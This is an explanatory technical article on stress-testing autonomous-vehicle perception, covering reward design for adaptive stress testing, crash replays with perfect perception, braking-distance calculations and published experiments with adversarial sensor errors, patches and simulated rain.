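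The reward uses logarithms of probabilities because the agent maximises a sum, while the probability of a sequence of independent disturbances is a product. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of that product, so the sequence with the highest sum is the most likely. Lee and colleagues use a discount factor of 1 because a smaller one would penalise late disturbances less than early ones. If the penalty for ending without a failure is large enough, the agent looks first for a failure and then for the most likely way to reach it.

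For missed detections, the developer would need a probability for each pattern of misses. If misses are independent and have the 10% chance used earlier, six in a row add $6 \log 0.1$, or −13.8. If instead a new gap has a 2% chance of starting and an 80% chance of continuing from one step to the next, the same six misses add only −5.0, which makes them about 6,500 times as likely. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows how much the agent's choices depend on the probability model.

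*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives an example from a crosswalk test with errors in the pedestrian's measured position. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in one version of the test and 1 metre in another, so an error of 1 metre was extreme in the first version and ordinary in the second. With the larger errors, the failures the method found included some in which sensor noise made the vehicle misjudge where the pedestrian was.

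*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* adapts the reward to a car approaching a crosswalk. The agent gets 0 points for a collision. If the run ends without one, it loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. At every earlier step, it loses $\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the disturbance and its expected value. With a single source of error, $M$ is the number of standard deviations between the two.

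This substitute for the log-probability can rank disturbances in the wrong order. For normally distributed errors, the log-probability falls by $M^2/2$, so one error of four standard deviations lowers it by 8, while four errors of one standard deviation lower it by only 2 in total. The four small errors are therefore much more likely. With $\log(1+M)$, the penalty is 1.6 for the large error and 2.8 for the four small ones, so the agent is penalized less for the large error. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* subtracts $M$ itself, which makes the two penalties equal. A tester who wants the most likely failure should probably use the actual log-probability where the model provides one.

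The penalties for missing the target are also far larger than the penalties for unlikely disturbances. The run that ends at 4 metres would lose 14,000 points and the one that ends at 7 metres would lose 17,000. A run with a hundred steps of disturbances, each ten standard deviations from normal, would lose only about 240 points for them. So the agent will accept almost any disturbance that causes a collision, and only then look for a more plausible one. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) makes the penalties for a miss ten times as large. The part of the penalty that depends on distance speeds up learning by encouraging the pedestrian to end early trials closer to the car.

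In its usual form, this reward would produce too many crashes that involve no missed detection. If a sudden step into the road and a sensor error are each enough to cause a crash, the agent will choose the step when the developer's model makes it more likely. It may even walk into a car that has already stopped. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* identifies such unavoidable collisions and repeats of the same failure as the method's two main weaknesses.

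Its remedy for unavoidable collisions uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that define a minimum safe distance and how a road user must respond when the gap becomes too small. A collision counts only if the ego vehicle broke these rules in more than a chosen fraction of the steps. (In the published formula, a run without such a collision loses more points the more often the vehicle broke the rules. This looks like a sign error, since the aim is to encourage runs in which the vehicle is at fault.)

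The rules would exclude a crash in which a pedestrian walks into the side of a stopped car. They would keep a crash in which the ego vehicle didn't brake because it failed to detect the pedestrian, but also one in which it detected the pedestrian and braked too gently. They therefore distinguish the vehicle's faults from the pedestrian's, but not perception faults from planning faults.

### Rewarding the miss itself

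A developer interested in the detector could reward the agent directly for making it fail. This would be pointless with injected misses, because the agent could choose missed perception at every step and collect the full reward. With a real detector running on simulated sensor data, the reward could be

$$r^{\text{detector}}_t = v_t\,(1 - q_t),$$

where $v_t$ is 1 if the agent is in the ego vehicle's line of sight and 0 otherwise, and $q_t$ is the detector's score for the agent, or 0 if it proposes no matching box. A visible pedestrian with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one whom the detector misses completely earns 1. Without $v_t$, he could earn the full reward by standing behind a wall.

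The score lets the agent learn before it has caused a miss. If turning sideways lowers the pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent receives a higher reward, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the pedestrian. If the developer rewarded only scores below the threshold, an untrained agent might go through thousands of runs without receiving any reward.

This reward would mainly produce misses that don't matter. A person standing on the pavement 70 metres away, where the LiDAR receives few points from him, might have a score of 0.1 for a hundred steps and earn 90. A jaywalker with the same score for the last six steps before the car hits him would earn 5.4 for those steps. The agent would therefore learn to stand far away, and the developer would find that the detector is bad at long range, which was probably already known.

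One way to correct this is to weight each miss by the danger it creates. *What Does Really Count* (2023) describes earlier work that uses distance and time to collision to identify the road users who matter for safety and to judge whether a misdetection is critical. Time to collision is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a car approaching a pedestrian 20 metres directly ahead at 8 metres per second, it is 2.5 seconds. The person on the pavement is not on a collision course, so failing to detect him would earn no reward.

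The reward should depend on distance as well as time to collision, at least for people close to the road. A jaywalker waiting at the kerb isn't on a collision course, so a reward based on time to collision alone would ignore a failure to detect him. But if the detector misses him for the second before he steps out, the planner loses a second in which it could have slowed down.

### Replaying the crash with perfect perception

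Even if a run contains both a miss and a crash, the miss may not have caused the crash. The jaywalker pseudocode therefore replays the run with perfect perception and counts the crash only if it no longer happens.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar procedure for comparing two systems. A tester finds a failure of one system by stress testing, replays the scenario on a baseline system, and keeps the case only if the baseline avoids the failure. In their experiments, the baseline was an older aircraft collision-avoidance system. Using the same ego vehicle with perfect perception as the baseline extends their idea, and is supported by reasoning rather than an experiment. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) uses a partly similar setup. Its simulations take the other cars' movements from a single run without perception errors, so the errors can't change what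 those cars do.

The check has four possible outcomes:

| With the misses | With perfect perception | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | The misses made the difference |
| Crash | Crash | Planner fault or unavoidable collision |
| No crash | No crash | The misses were harmless |
| No crash | Crash | The misses happened to prevent a crash |

The last of these can happen. A car that overlooks a pedestrian and keeps its speed may pass before he steps into its path, while one that detects him and brakes gently may reach that point just as he does.

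The result depends on what "perfect" means. If the simulator gives the planner the position of every road user, including the jaywalker behind the parked car, a crash caused purely by occlusion will also disappear, and the developer may blame a detector that could not have detected him. If the simulator gives only the positions of road users in the line of sight, that crash will remain. Running both versions is worthwhile because a crash that disappears only when the planner is given the positions of hidden road users is due to occlusion, not the detector.

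The jaywalker's movements cause a similar difficulty. If he repeats his recorded path, he may walk into a car that has stopped for him, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the misses made no difference. Ignoring contact with a stationary car solves most of this problem. If the trained network chooses his movements again instead, it may make him collide with the car in another way, and the two runs can no longer be compared fairly.

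Some crashes happen so narrowly that any small change would prevent them. To guard against this, the developer can require the ego vehicle to stay clear by a margin, such as a metre, in the replay. If the vehicle failed to detect the agent more than once, the developer can restore the missed detections one at a time to find out which mattered.

Lee and colleagues go further and build the comparison into the reward. They run two simulations side by side, one with the system under test and one with the baseline, and reward the agent for making the former fail while the latter stays safe. Leaving out the log-probabilities, the total is

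$$R = R_E\,(F_1 - F_2) - d_1 + d_2.$$

$F_1$ is 1 if the system under test fails and 0 otherwise, and $d_1$ is its miss distance, or 0 if it fails. $F_2$ and $d_2$ are the same quantities for the baseline.

This reward addresses the weakness of the closing reward by comparing the simulation with one in which the ego vehicle has perfect perception. If the vehicle comes within 4 metres of the agent because it failed to detect it, but would have stayed 7 metres away with perfect perception, the agent earns $7 - 4 = 3$. An agent that is always detected earns nothing, even if it throws itself in front of the car, because the two simulations are identical.

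$R_E$ can't be 0 here, as it usually is in ordinary adaptive stress testing, because a harmless run could then earn more than a crash. A crash that would have been a 7-metre miss with perfect perception would earn 7. A harmless run in which the vehicle passes the agent at 5 metres, but would have passed at 15 with perfect perception, would earn 10. With $R_E = 100$, the crash earns 107 and the harmless run still earns 10.

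Running two simulations roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Replaying only the near-collisions takes much less, but Lee and colleagues point out that the search then ignores how the baseline behaves. An agent rewarded only for closeness could use most of its episodes to produce crashes that are rejected on replay.

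## When does a missed detection lead to a collision?

A missed detection causes a collision when it leaves the ego vehicle too little distance to stop. Suppose the vehicle travels at 12 metres per second (27 mph), takes half a second to react, and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 6 metres while reacting and $12^2/(2 \times 6) = 12$ metres while braking, so it needs 18 metres to stop.

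Now suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path 30 metres ahead, and the perception stack misses him for the first half second. The car travels 6 metres in that time and has 24 left, so it still stops with 6 metres to spare. If he is only 20 metres ahead when the same miss starts, the car has 14 metres left. It uses 6 of them to react and 8 to brake, and hits him at

$$\sqrt{12^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 8} \approx 6.9 \text{ m/s},$$

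or about 15 mph. Without the miss, it would have stopped 2 metres short of him.

For a car with speed $v$, reaction time $t_r$ and braking rate $a$, the longest harmless miss when the pedestrian is $d$ metres ahead is

$$t_{\max} = \frac{d - v\,t_r - v^2/(2a)}{v}.$$

With the same reaction time and braking rate, this gives:

| Speed | 15 m ahead | 20 m ahead | 30 m ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 m/s | 0.71 s | 1.33 s | 2.58 s |
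| 12 m/s | hits anyway | 0.17 s | 1.00 s |
| 16 m/s | hits anyway | hits anyway | 0.04 s |

"Hits anyway" in the table means that the car could not stop in time even with perfect detection, and a miss only makes the impact harder. Speed has a large effect on how many frames the detector can miss without causing a collision. If the detector runs ten times a second and the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, it can miss him for one frame when the car is travelling at 12 m/s and for thirteen frames at 8 m/s.

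The formula assumes that the pedestrian stays in the car's path and that the car doesn't swerve. In the example with the collision, the car takes about 1.8 seconds to reach him. At a walking pace of 1.5 m/s he covers 2.8 metres in that time, which may be enough to get clear of a car 2 metres wide. The formula also assumes the car hasn't started braking. If it was already slowing down for him when he dropped off the list, it can fail to detect him for longer and still stop in time.

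### How a tracker bridges the gap

The half-second miss does not cause a collision if the tracker keeps the pedestrian on the list for that long, because the car then starts to react when he is 20 metres away and stops after travelling 18 metres.

This works only if the tracker was already following him when the miss began. If the detector overlooks someone from the moment he comes into view, there is no track to extend. The extrapolated position also has to be roughly right. A tracker will usually predict that a pedestrian standing at the kerb stays there. If he steps out during the gap, the planner receives a position on the kerb when he is already 75 centimetres into the road. The patent's jaywalker could exploit this error by stepping out during such a gap.

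If a gap in detection is slightly longer than the tracker's memory, the pedestrian can also stay off the tracker's list for longer than the difference between the two. Suppose the memory lasts 0.5 seconds, the gap lasts 0.6, and the tracker needs three detections in a row to open a new track. The pedestrian is then off the list for about 0.3 seconds, because the tracker has to wait for two more frames after the detector finds him again. A longer memory would avoid this, but the car would then brake more often for people who have already gone.

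### Crashes with excellent perception scores

Developers usually judge a detector by a score averaged over many frames and objects. This score can be excellent even in a run that ends in a crash, because the crash may depend on only a few frames. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, researchers at the British company Five AI searched for such runs.

They wrote the errors directly into the detections, so these are injected misses. At each step, their search could shift the reported position of each nearby car, rotate it, or delete the car altogether. The aim was to find the errors with the highest perception score that still made the ego vehicle crash. One of the scores was the nuScenes detection score (NDS), named after a public driving dataset. Half of it measures how reliably the detector finds objects, and the other half measures how accurate their reported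 properties are, such as position, size and heading. The researchers also used a version that penalises long gaps:

$$\text{NDS-t} = \frac{\text{NDS} + (1 - g)}{2},$$

where $g$ is the longest unbroken gap as a fraction of a car's track. They added this because trackers usually remove short flickers, while a long gap reaches the planner.

The search begins by deleting all detections of one car for the whole run. If the ego vehicle crashes, the search shortens the gap from both ends for as long as the crash still happens. It then restores some of the deleted detections at random, with small errors in position and heading, and keeps a change if the score goes up and the vehicle still crashes. This is much simpler than training an agent by reinforcement learning, and it doesn't need access to the planner's code either.

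The researchers tested two planners in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One planner, which calculates a path by optimisation, had to overtake a stationary car with oncoming traffic, turn left across traffic, and turn right into traffic. The other, which keeps to a fixed path and adjusts its speed to the car in front, had to follow a car moving at constant speed, and then a car that overtook a stationary vehicle. None of the scenarios included pedestrians. The tracker kept a car on its list for one second after losing it.

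Before the search, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the errors of BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data. They adjusted the ego vehicle's settings until it got through 100 random samples of these errors in each scenario without a collision. The search still found crashes in all five scenarios:

| Scenario | Missed detections, no other errors | Missed detections, with small errors added | Average position error | NDS-t |
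|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Following a car | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
| Following an overtaking car | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Overtaking | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Left turn | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

The position errors and scores come from the runs with small errors added. When the search maximised NDS-t, most of the resulting crashes had better scores than BEVFusion did on any scene in the real validation data. When it maximised plain NDS instead, the left-turn crash again needed only one missed detection, with an average position error of 6 centimetres and an NDS of 0.98.

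These results are more alarming for perception scores than for missed detections. When the search could use only misses, it had to delete between 9% and 37% of all detections in the run, in one unbroken stretch, to cause a collision. The single miss in the left turn can't have caused the crash alone, because the tracker would have bridged it. The position errors were probably the main cause. The researchers noticed that some attacks shift the reported position in successive groups of frames, which may distort the tracker's estimate of the other car's speed. At ten frames a second, a shift that grows by 10 centimetres per frame would add 1 m/s to that car's apparent speed. A developer who looked only for missing objects would overlook this failure.

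It is unclear how often a real detector would make such errors. Under the statistical model, they were fairly typical of BEVFusion, in the 95th to 99th percentile of likelihood compared with real scenes. But when the researchers altered the errors at random, many of the crashes soon disappeared while the perception scores stayed high. Each crash therefore depends on a fairly specific sequence of errors, and the researchers could not calculate the total probability of all such sequences. The 100 crash-free samples are still compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3% in each scenario.

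The other cars follow fixed paths, but the researchers report little difference from a closed-loop simulation because the cars in these scenarios hardly react to each other. The difference would probably be larger with a pedestrian who can jump back.

### Errors that do not change how the car drives

Most attacks on perception fool the detector without affecting the car. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with stop signs. They printed signs with patterns that earlier researchers had designed to hide them from detectors, filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controls, and deleted the stop sign from its detections at the measured rates.

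The car never ran the stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, although the attacks had success rates of up to 71.2% against the detectors. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker was already tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 metres the detector didn't find the unaltered sign either. The unaltered sign's miss rate, averaged the same way, is 66.4%, so the pattern added only about 5 percentage points.

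Cars are not necessarily safe from such attacks. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the stop-sign attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the sizes at which the sign appears to the camera, the share of runs with a violation rose by around 70%. The earlier attacks had mostly caused misses that didn't affect whether the car committed a violation.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested false detections instead of misses, but their results also suggest that an error has to last. They dressed simulated pedestrians in shirts printed with a red flower, altered so that a detector would report a stop sign. The car's software, SimLingo, uses a language model to interpret camera images. One pedestrian wearing the altered flower didn't make the car stop in any of the ten runs where he stood still or the ten where he walked. Yet the software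 reported stop signs about 18 times per run when he stood still, compared with 10 times for a plain shirt.

The researchers then split the picture between two pedestrians, placed so that the halves lined up from the camera's position. The car stopped for a non-existent sign in 5 of 10 runs when the pair walked along the pavement at roughly the car's speed, but never when they stood still. Walking kept the picture in view for longer, and the car had already slowed by the time it reached the junction.

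The evidence that altering the picture matters is weak. An ordinary flower split between two walking pedestrians stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and plain shirts stopped it in 1 of 10. With so few runs, the difference between the altered picture's 5 stops and the ordinary flower's 3 could easily be chance. The evidence that movement matters is much stronger. Across all the shirts tested on pairs, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs with walking pedestrians and in none of 70 with standing ones.

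With the walking pairs, the software reported pedestrians 4.6 times per run when they wore plain shirts, 1.6 times when they wore shirts with the altered flower, and 0.9 times when they wore shirts with the ordinary one. The flower pictures may have made the software overlook the people wearing them. Since the pedestrians stayed on the pavement, the experiment doesn't show whether the car would have hit them.

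Other parts of the driving software can also cancel out an error, even a lasting one. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. The attacks placed printed patterns in the simulated streets and left the programs unchanged. Patterns designed to make the car stop worked on all three. Patterns designed to make it steer wrongly misled the neural networks of two programs, TCP and NEAT, but the cars kept to their lanes.

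If the direction chosen by TCP's network differs too much from the direction of the next GPS point on the route, a rule makes the car follow the GPS point. With this rule switched off, the attack made TCP leave its lane. NEAT has a similar rule but resisted the attack even without it, probably because of the controller that converts its planned path into steering commands. The researchers estimate that the GPS rules make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

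Neither safeguard would help with a missed pedestrian. A GPS route shows the direction of the road but not who is on it. TCP resisted the steering attack because it had a second source of information about the correct direction. A second source of information about a pedestrian would have to be another sensor or a memory of where the pedestrian was.

### Crashes without a missed detection

A collision doesn't prove that the car failed to detect what it hit. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and produces a planned path. The model has no separate list of detected objects for a developer to check.

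The researchers made 144 simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead, and matching scenes without it. They trained a simple classifier to detect the obstacle from the model's internal representation of the images. The classifier scored 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle.

These were single plans, and a car that keeps replanning might correct itself. So the researchers also ran a closed-loop test in which a car ahead either drove on or stopped. In the 24 scenes where the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid the stopped car, it slowed by only about 2 m/s and touched the car in 13. It never touched the car that drove on. In a similar test with a stationary car 40 metres ahead, most runs ended in a front collision, although the ego vehicle would have needed to brake at no more than 1.4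 m/s² to avoid it. That is less than a quarter of the braking rate in the example at the start.

The model seems to rely too heavily on the car's recent speed. In 273 recorded real scenes, the distance it planned to travel correlated at 0.65 with the car's speed and hardly at all with the distance to the object ahead. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and a good driver wouldn't have braked for them either. The researchers got more convincing evidence by turning a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane. The share of the model's written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

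To test whether the model could brake properly, the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and adjusted the path during generation to make it stop short. In the 24 scenes that required braking, contacts fell from 13 to none.

This result suggests that the check that replays a crash with perfect perception can misidentify the cause. The crash disappears when the model receives the obstacle's exact position, so a developer using the check would blame a missed detection, even though the model's internal representation already contained the obstacle. The researchers' method also forces the path to take that position into account, which may be what prevents the crash. With a conventional perception stack, the developer can avoid this confusion by checking whether the object was on the list of detected objects.

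Whether this counts as a perception failure depends partly on the definition. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier shows only that the information was present, not that the model used it. If the rest of the network can't use the information, the effect is much the same as a missed detection. But a better camera or more training images of obstacles might not fix it. The hazards were all simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens on real roads.

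### Designs that tolerate misses

A vehicle can treat a pedestrian's sudden disappearance as a warning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train a braking system in CARLA. In one version of the scenario, a van hides a previously visible pedestrian, who then crosses suddenly.

Their program examines each camera image and adds up three risks: a pedestrian on or near the road, a zebra crossing (perhaps hidden by other vehicles), and a pedestrian who was present in the previous image but has vanished. If the total is high enough, the braking system no longer earns a reward for speed. It instead pays a penalty that includes

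$$\zeta\,\frac{v^2}{d + \epsilon},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $d$ is the distance to the pedestrian, $\zeta$ is a weight, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At the same distance, driving at 12 m/s costs 2.25 times as much as driving at 8 m/s.

This rule should help with both kinds of disappearance, because it doesn't depend on whether the van hid the pedestrian or the software failed to detect him. But the published version compares only the two latest images, so the warning ends after one step, even though the program stores the last ten. Keeping the warning active for all ten would make more sense, since someone behind a van is just as dangerous a moment later. On 1,315 images from real Audi recordings, the method's labels differed moderately from those of a human annotator, and it flagged some unsafe moments that the annotator had missed.

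Another defence is a second sensor. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss a pedestrian 5% of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss the pedestrian only 0.25% of the time. The actual benefit is smaller because heavy rain or fog affects both sensors at once. The car also has to brake when only one sensor detects something, so it brakes more often for false detections.

*Perception Simplex* (2022) proposes a separate LiDAR check that runs alongside the main perception software. The check doesn't use a neural network. It looks for sharp changes in slope between neighbouring LiDAR points, which distinguish an obstacle from the ground. The calculation is simple enough to prove which obstacles it will find. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) summarises the condition as

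$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $y$ is the obstacle's height, $x$ is its distance, and $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If the check finds a dangerous obstacle that the main software has missed, it takes over and stops the car.

The guaranteed distance also limits how fast the car can safely drive. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, a car that is certain to detect a pedestrian 18 metres away can drive at up to 12 m/s. By the rough rule in *Perception Simplex*, haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth, for example from 75 metres to 7.5. The car could then drive at only about 7 m/s, even if range were the only limit.

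The guarantee doesn't cover a jaywalker behind a parked car. *Perception Simplex* treats fully hidden obstacles as unnecessary to detect, because a car that avoids the object in front will also avoid whatever is behind it. That holds for traffic behind a wall, but a pedestrian can walk out. The check should find him once he emerges, though by then the car may be too close to stop. *Synergistic Simplex* points out that the car may also drive too cautiously, because the check can respond only with a full stop, though slowing down would often be enough.

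For road users that no sensor can reach, the vehicle has to slow down in advance or move to where it can see more. Jia, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception*, compared four planners in CARLA. They used reinforcement learning to train one of them, Pad-AI, which receives a map of the area the car can see. During training, other road users emerged from hidden areas at various times and speeds. Each planner drove 100 runs in each scenario:

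| Planner | Overtaking a truck | T-junction | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden areas | 37% crashed, 63% arrived | 46% crashed, 54% arrived | 77% crashed, 23% arrived |
| Allows for every position a hidden road user could reach | 0% crashed, 100% arrived | 0% crashed, 23% arrived | 0% crashed, 12% arrived |
| Treats hidden road users as opponents in a game | 0% crashed, 100% arrived | 0% crashed, 100% arrived | 33% crashed, 67% arrived |
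| Pad-AI | 0% crashed, 100% arrived | 0% crashed, 100% arrived | 0% crashed, 100% arrived |

The second planner avoided every collision but was so cautious that it usually failed to get through the junctions. Pad-AI slowed as it approached and sped up as its view improved. Behind the truck, it moved out slightly to look for oncoming traffic before deciding whether to overtake. At the crossroads, its average speed in successful runs was 7.1 m/s, compared with 11.7 m/s for the planner that ignored hidden areas. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, the lower speed shortens the stopping distance from about 17 metres to 8.

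Pad-AI's perfect record is partly due to how it was tested. Jia and colleagues trained it on the same kinds of encounter they used in the test, and dangerous road users emerged far more often than they would on a real road. The percentages are useful for comparing the planners but don't predict crash rates.

The simulator also calculated an exact map of the areas the car could see. When the researchers removed this map from Pad-AI's input, the success rate in overtaking fell by 42%. The map would give no warning of someone the detector overlooks in plain view, because it would mark that area as visible.

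## What do experiments show when the adversary chooses the sensor errors?

Motional seems to have published no results for its scheme. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which an adversary chooses other sensor errors, such as a wrong position for a pedestrian, simulated rain in LiDAR data, or a disturbed camera image. Many of these errors give the vehicle the wrong location for a road user instead of making it miss the road user.

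### Measurement errors at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an early experiment in which the ego vehicle approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph with no other traffic. The adversary controls each pedestrian's acceleration and adds errors to the vehicle's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A tracker smooths these measurements before the driving software uses them. The adversary can't delete a pedestrian from the measurements, so the experiment contains no injected misses.

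However, the driving software ignores pedestrians until they step into the road, even when the sensors detect them. It is a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula for following the car ahead, and it treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a car to stop behind.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing the disturbances. One was Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and spends more runs on the promising branches. In its usual form, it picks the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximises

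$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated total reward after that action, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how much this matters. The other method was deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network outputs an average value for each disturbance and the simulator draws the actual disturbance from around it.

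Both methods found collisions in all three scenarios. A reward closer to zero means that the collision needed less unusual disturbances:

| Pedestrians at the start | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One, 2 m from the lane centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
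| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The researchers conclude that deep learning needs less than 1% of the steps that tree search needs, which is wrong for the pedestrian who starts 4 metres away, where the figure is 43%. They also multiplied the average step count for one run of tree search by 100, to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the result, but they mention no such multiplier for deep learning. With the nearer pedestrian, a single run of tree search took about 4.9 million steps, 6 times as many as deep learning. With two pedestrians, it took about 16 million, 16 times as many as deep learning. With the pedestrian 4 metres away, it took about 18,500, and deep learning took 43 times as many.

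In that scenario, a pedestrian who keeps walking gets hit. Random sampling would probably have found the collision almost immediately, but the researchers didn't try it. The stronger evidence for deep learning is that it found a more likely collision in every scenario.

The neural network did so partly by learning to keep the measurement errors close to zero, because the pedestrian's movements were enough to cause a crash. Tree search couldn't do this because it chose a random seed at each step, which determined the movements and the errors together. Small errors therefore accumulated over a hundred steps, and in the first scenario they account for 60 of tree search's 131 penalty points.

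An adversary that controlled the sensors therefore hardly used them. The researchers blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in two of the scenarios. They blamed the vehicle only in the scenario with the pedestrian 4 metres away, and they suggest fixing that by making the software look beyond the kerb. A developer studying perception errors would have learned almost nothing about them from these collisions.

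The neural network also needed access to the simulator's internal state and had to be trained separately for each starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* describes both as major problems and revises the method.

### Position errors and a commercial truck

The IDM is far easier to make crash than the software in a real driverless vehicle. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial planner for driverless trucks, with support from the trucking company Torc Robotics. In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. With random errors in that vehicle's measured position, the IDM crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner didn't crash in any of 2,000 runs.

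The errors follow a normal distribution that widens with distance. Their standard deviations, in metres, are

$$\sigma_x = 0.02x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625y + 0.2,$$

where $x$ is the distance along the road and $y$ the distance to the side. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, they are 2 metres and about 0.2 metres.

The adversary chose these errors at every step, and learned by deep reinforcement learning. The researchers compared it with random sampling and with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples of something, here sequences of sensor errors. They ran the truck with a batch of sequences, kept the 30% that brought it closest to the other vehicle, retrained the model on those, and repeated the process. After 1,000 training runs each, the two learned methods produced these results:

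| Method | Test runs | Collisions | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Reinforcement learning was by far the most efficient way to make the truck crash, but the errors it used were much less likely than those from the diffusion model, which were about as likely as random ones. The gap of 1,379 in log-likelihood corresponds to a factor of about $10^{599}$ if the logarithms are natural and the runs about equally long. Errors like these would practically never occur under the researchers' noise model.

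Warner and colleagues treat the noise model as an upper limit on the errors of any sensor that meets a given specification, so that a real truck should be at least as safe as the simulated one. However, a normal distribution has no largest error, so the adversary can choose errors that a sensor within the specification would practically never make.

The noise model may also make some realistic failures seem impossible, because it treats the error at each step as independent. The collisions required the other vehicle to appear too far to the left, presumably because this placed it outside the truck's path. If a position is wrong by two standard deviations for ten steps in a row, the model lowers the log-probability by 20. But a badly calibrated sensor makes the same error at every step, so it would be fairer to subtract 2 once. Missed detections also tend to cluster, so the model penalizes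 runs of them too heavily as well.

The adversary also shifted the vehicle to the right before shifting it to the left, which made the errors less likely and did not help cause the crash. The researchers describe this as a weakness of reinforcement learning. More training might have removed it, as it apparently did in the simpler crosswalk simulation.

To find out what the crashes had in common, they applied principal component analysis, which summarises many sequences by a few typical patterns, and found three groups. Replaying the average pattern of errors from each group caused a crash in every scenario they tried. The trained adversary also caused a crash in all 200 runs in which they moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away. These crashes are therefore much less fragile than those from Five AI's search, many of which disappeared after small random changes to the errors.

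The errors along the road varied a lot from crash to crash, while the sideways errors were similar. The researchers infer that errors along the road matter more. It seems at least as plausible that sideways errors matter more, because an error that can vary freely without preventing the crash probably isn't the main cause.

The researchers also checked whether the truck could still have stopped in the diffusion model's nine collisions. They classed four as unavoidable because at some point the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s². On average, though, the required braking did not exceed this limit until 0.23 seconds before impact. Any crash caused by late braking looks unavoidable that close to impact, so the truck might have avoided some of these four by braking earlier.

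### Simulated rain in LiDAR data

Neither of these simulations runs a detector. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) disturbed the LiDAR data itself and ran it through a real detector, tracker and forecasting network, so any missed objects result from errors in the sensor data. They used 123 recorded 20-second scenes from the nuScenes dataset, all in clear weather. A physical model of rain removed some of the LiDAR points, changed the measured distance of others, and added false reflections from raindrops.

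The adversary chose the rain rate and the random seed that determined which points the rain affected. It learned by tree search, without a neural network, and tried up to 2,000 sequences per scene. It looked for the most likely sequence that caused a failure. Tracking failed if the tracker lost a vehicle or placed it more than 2 metres from its true position. Forecasting failed if all five of the most confident forecasts ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. Failures that also occurred without rain didn't count.

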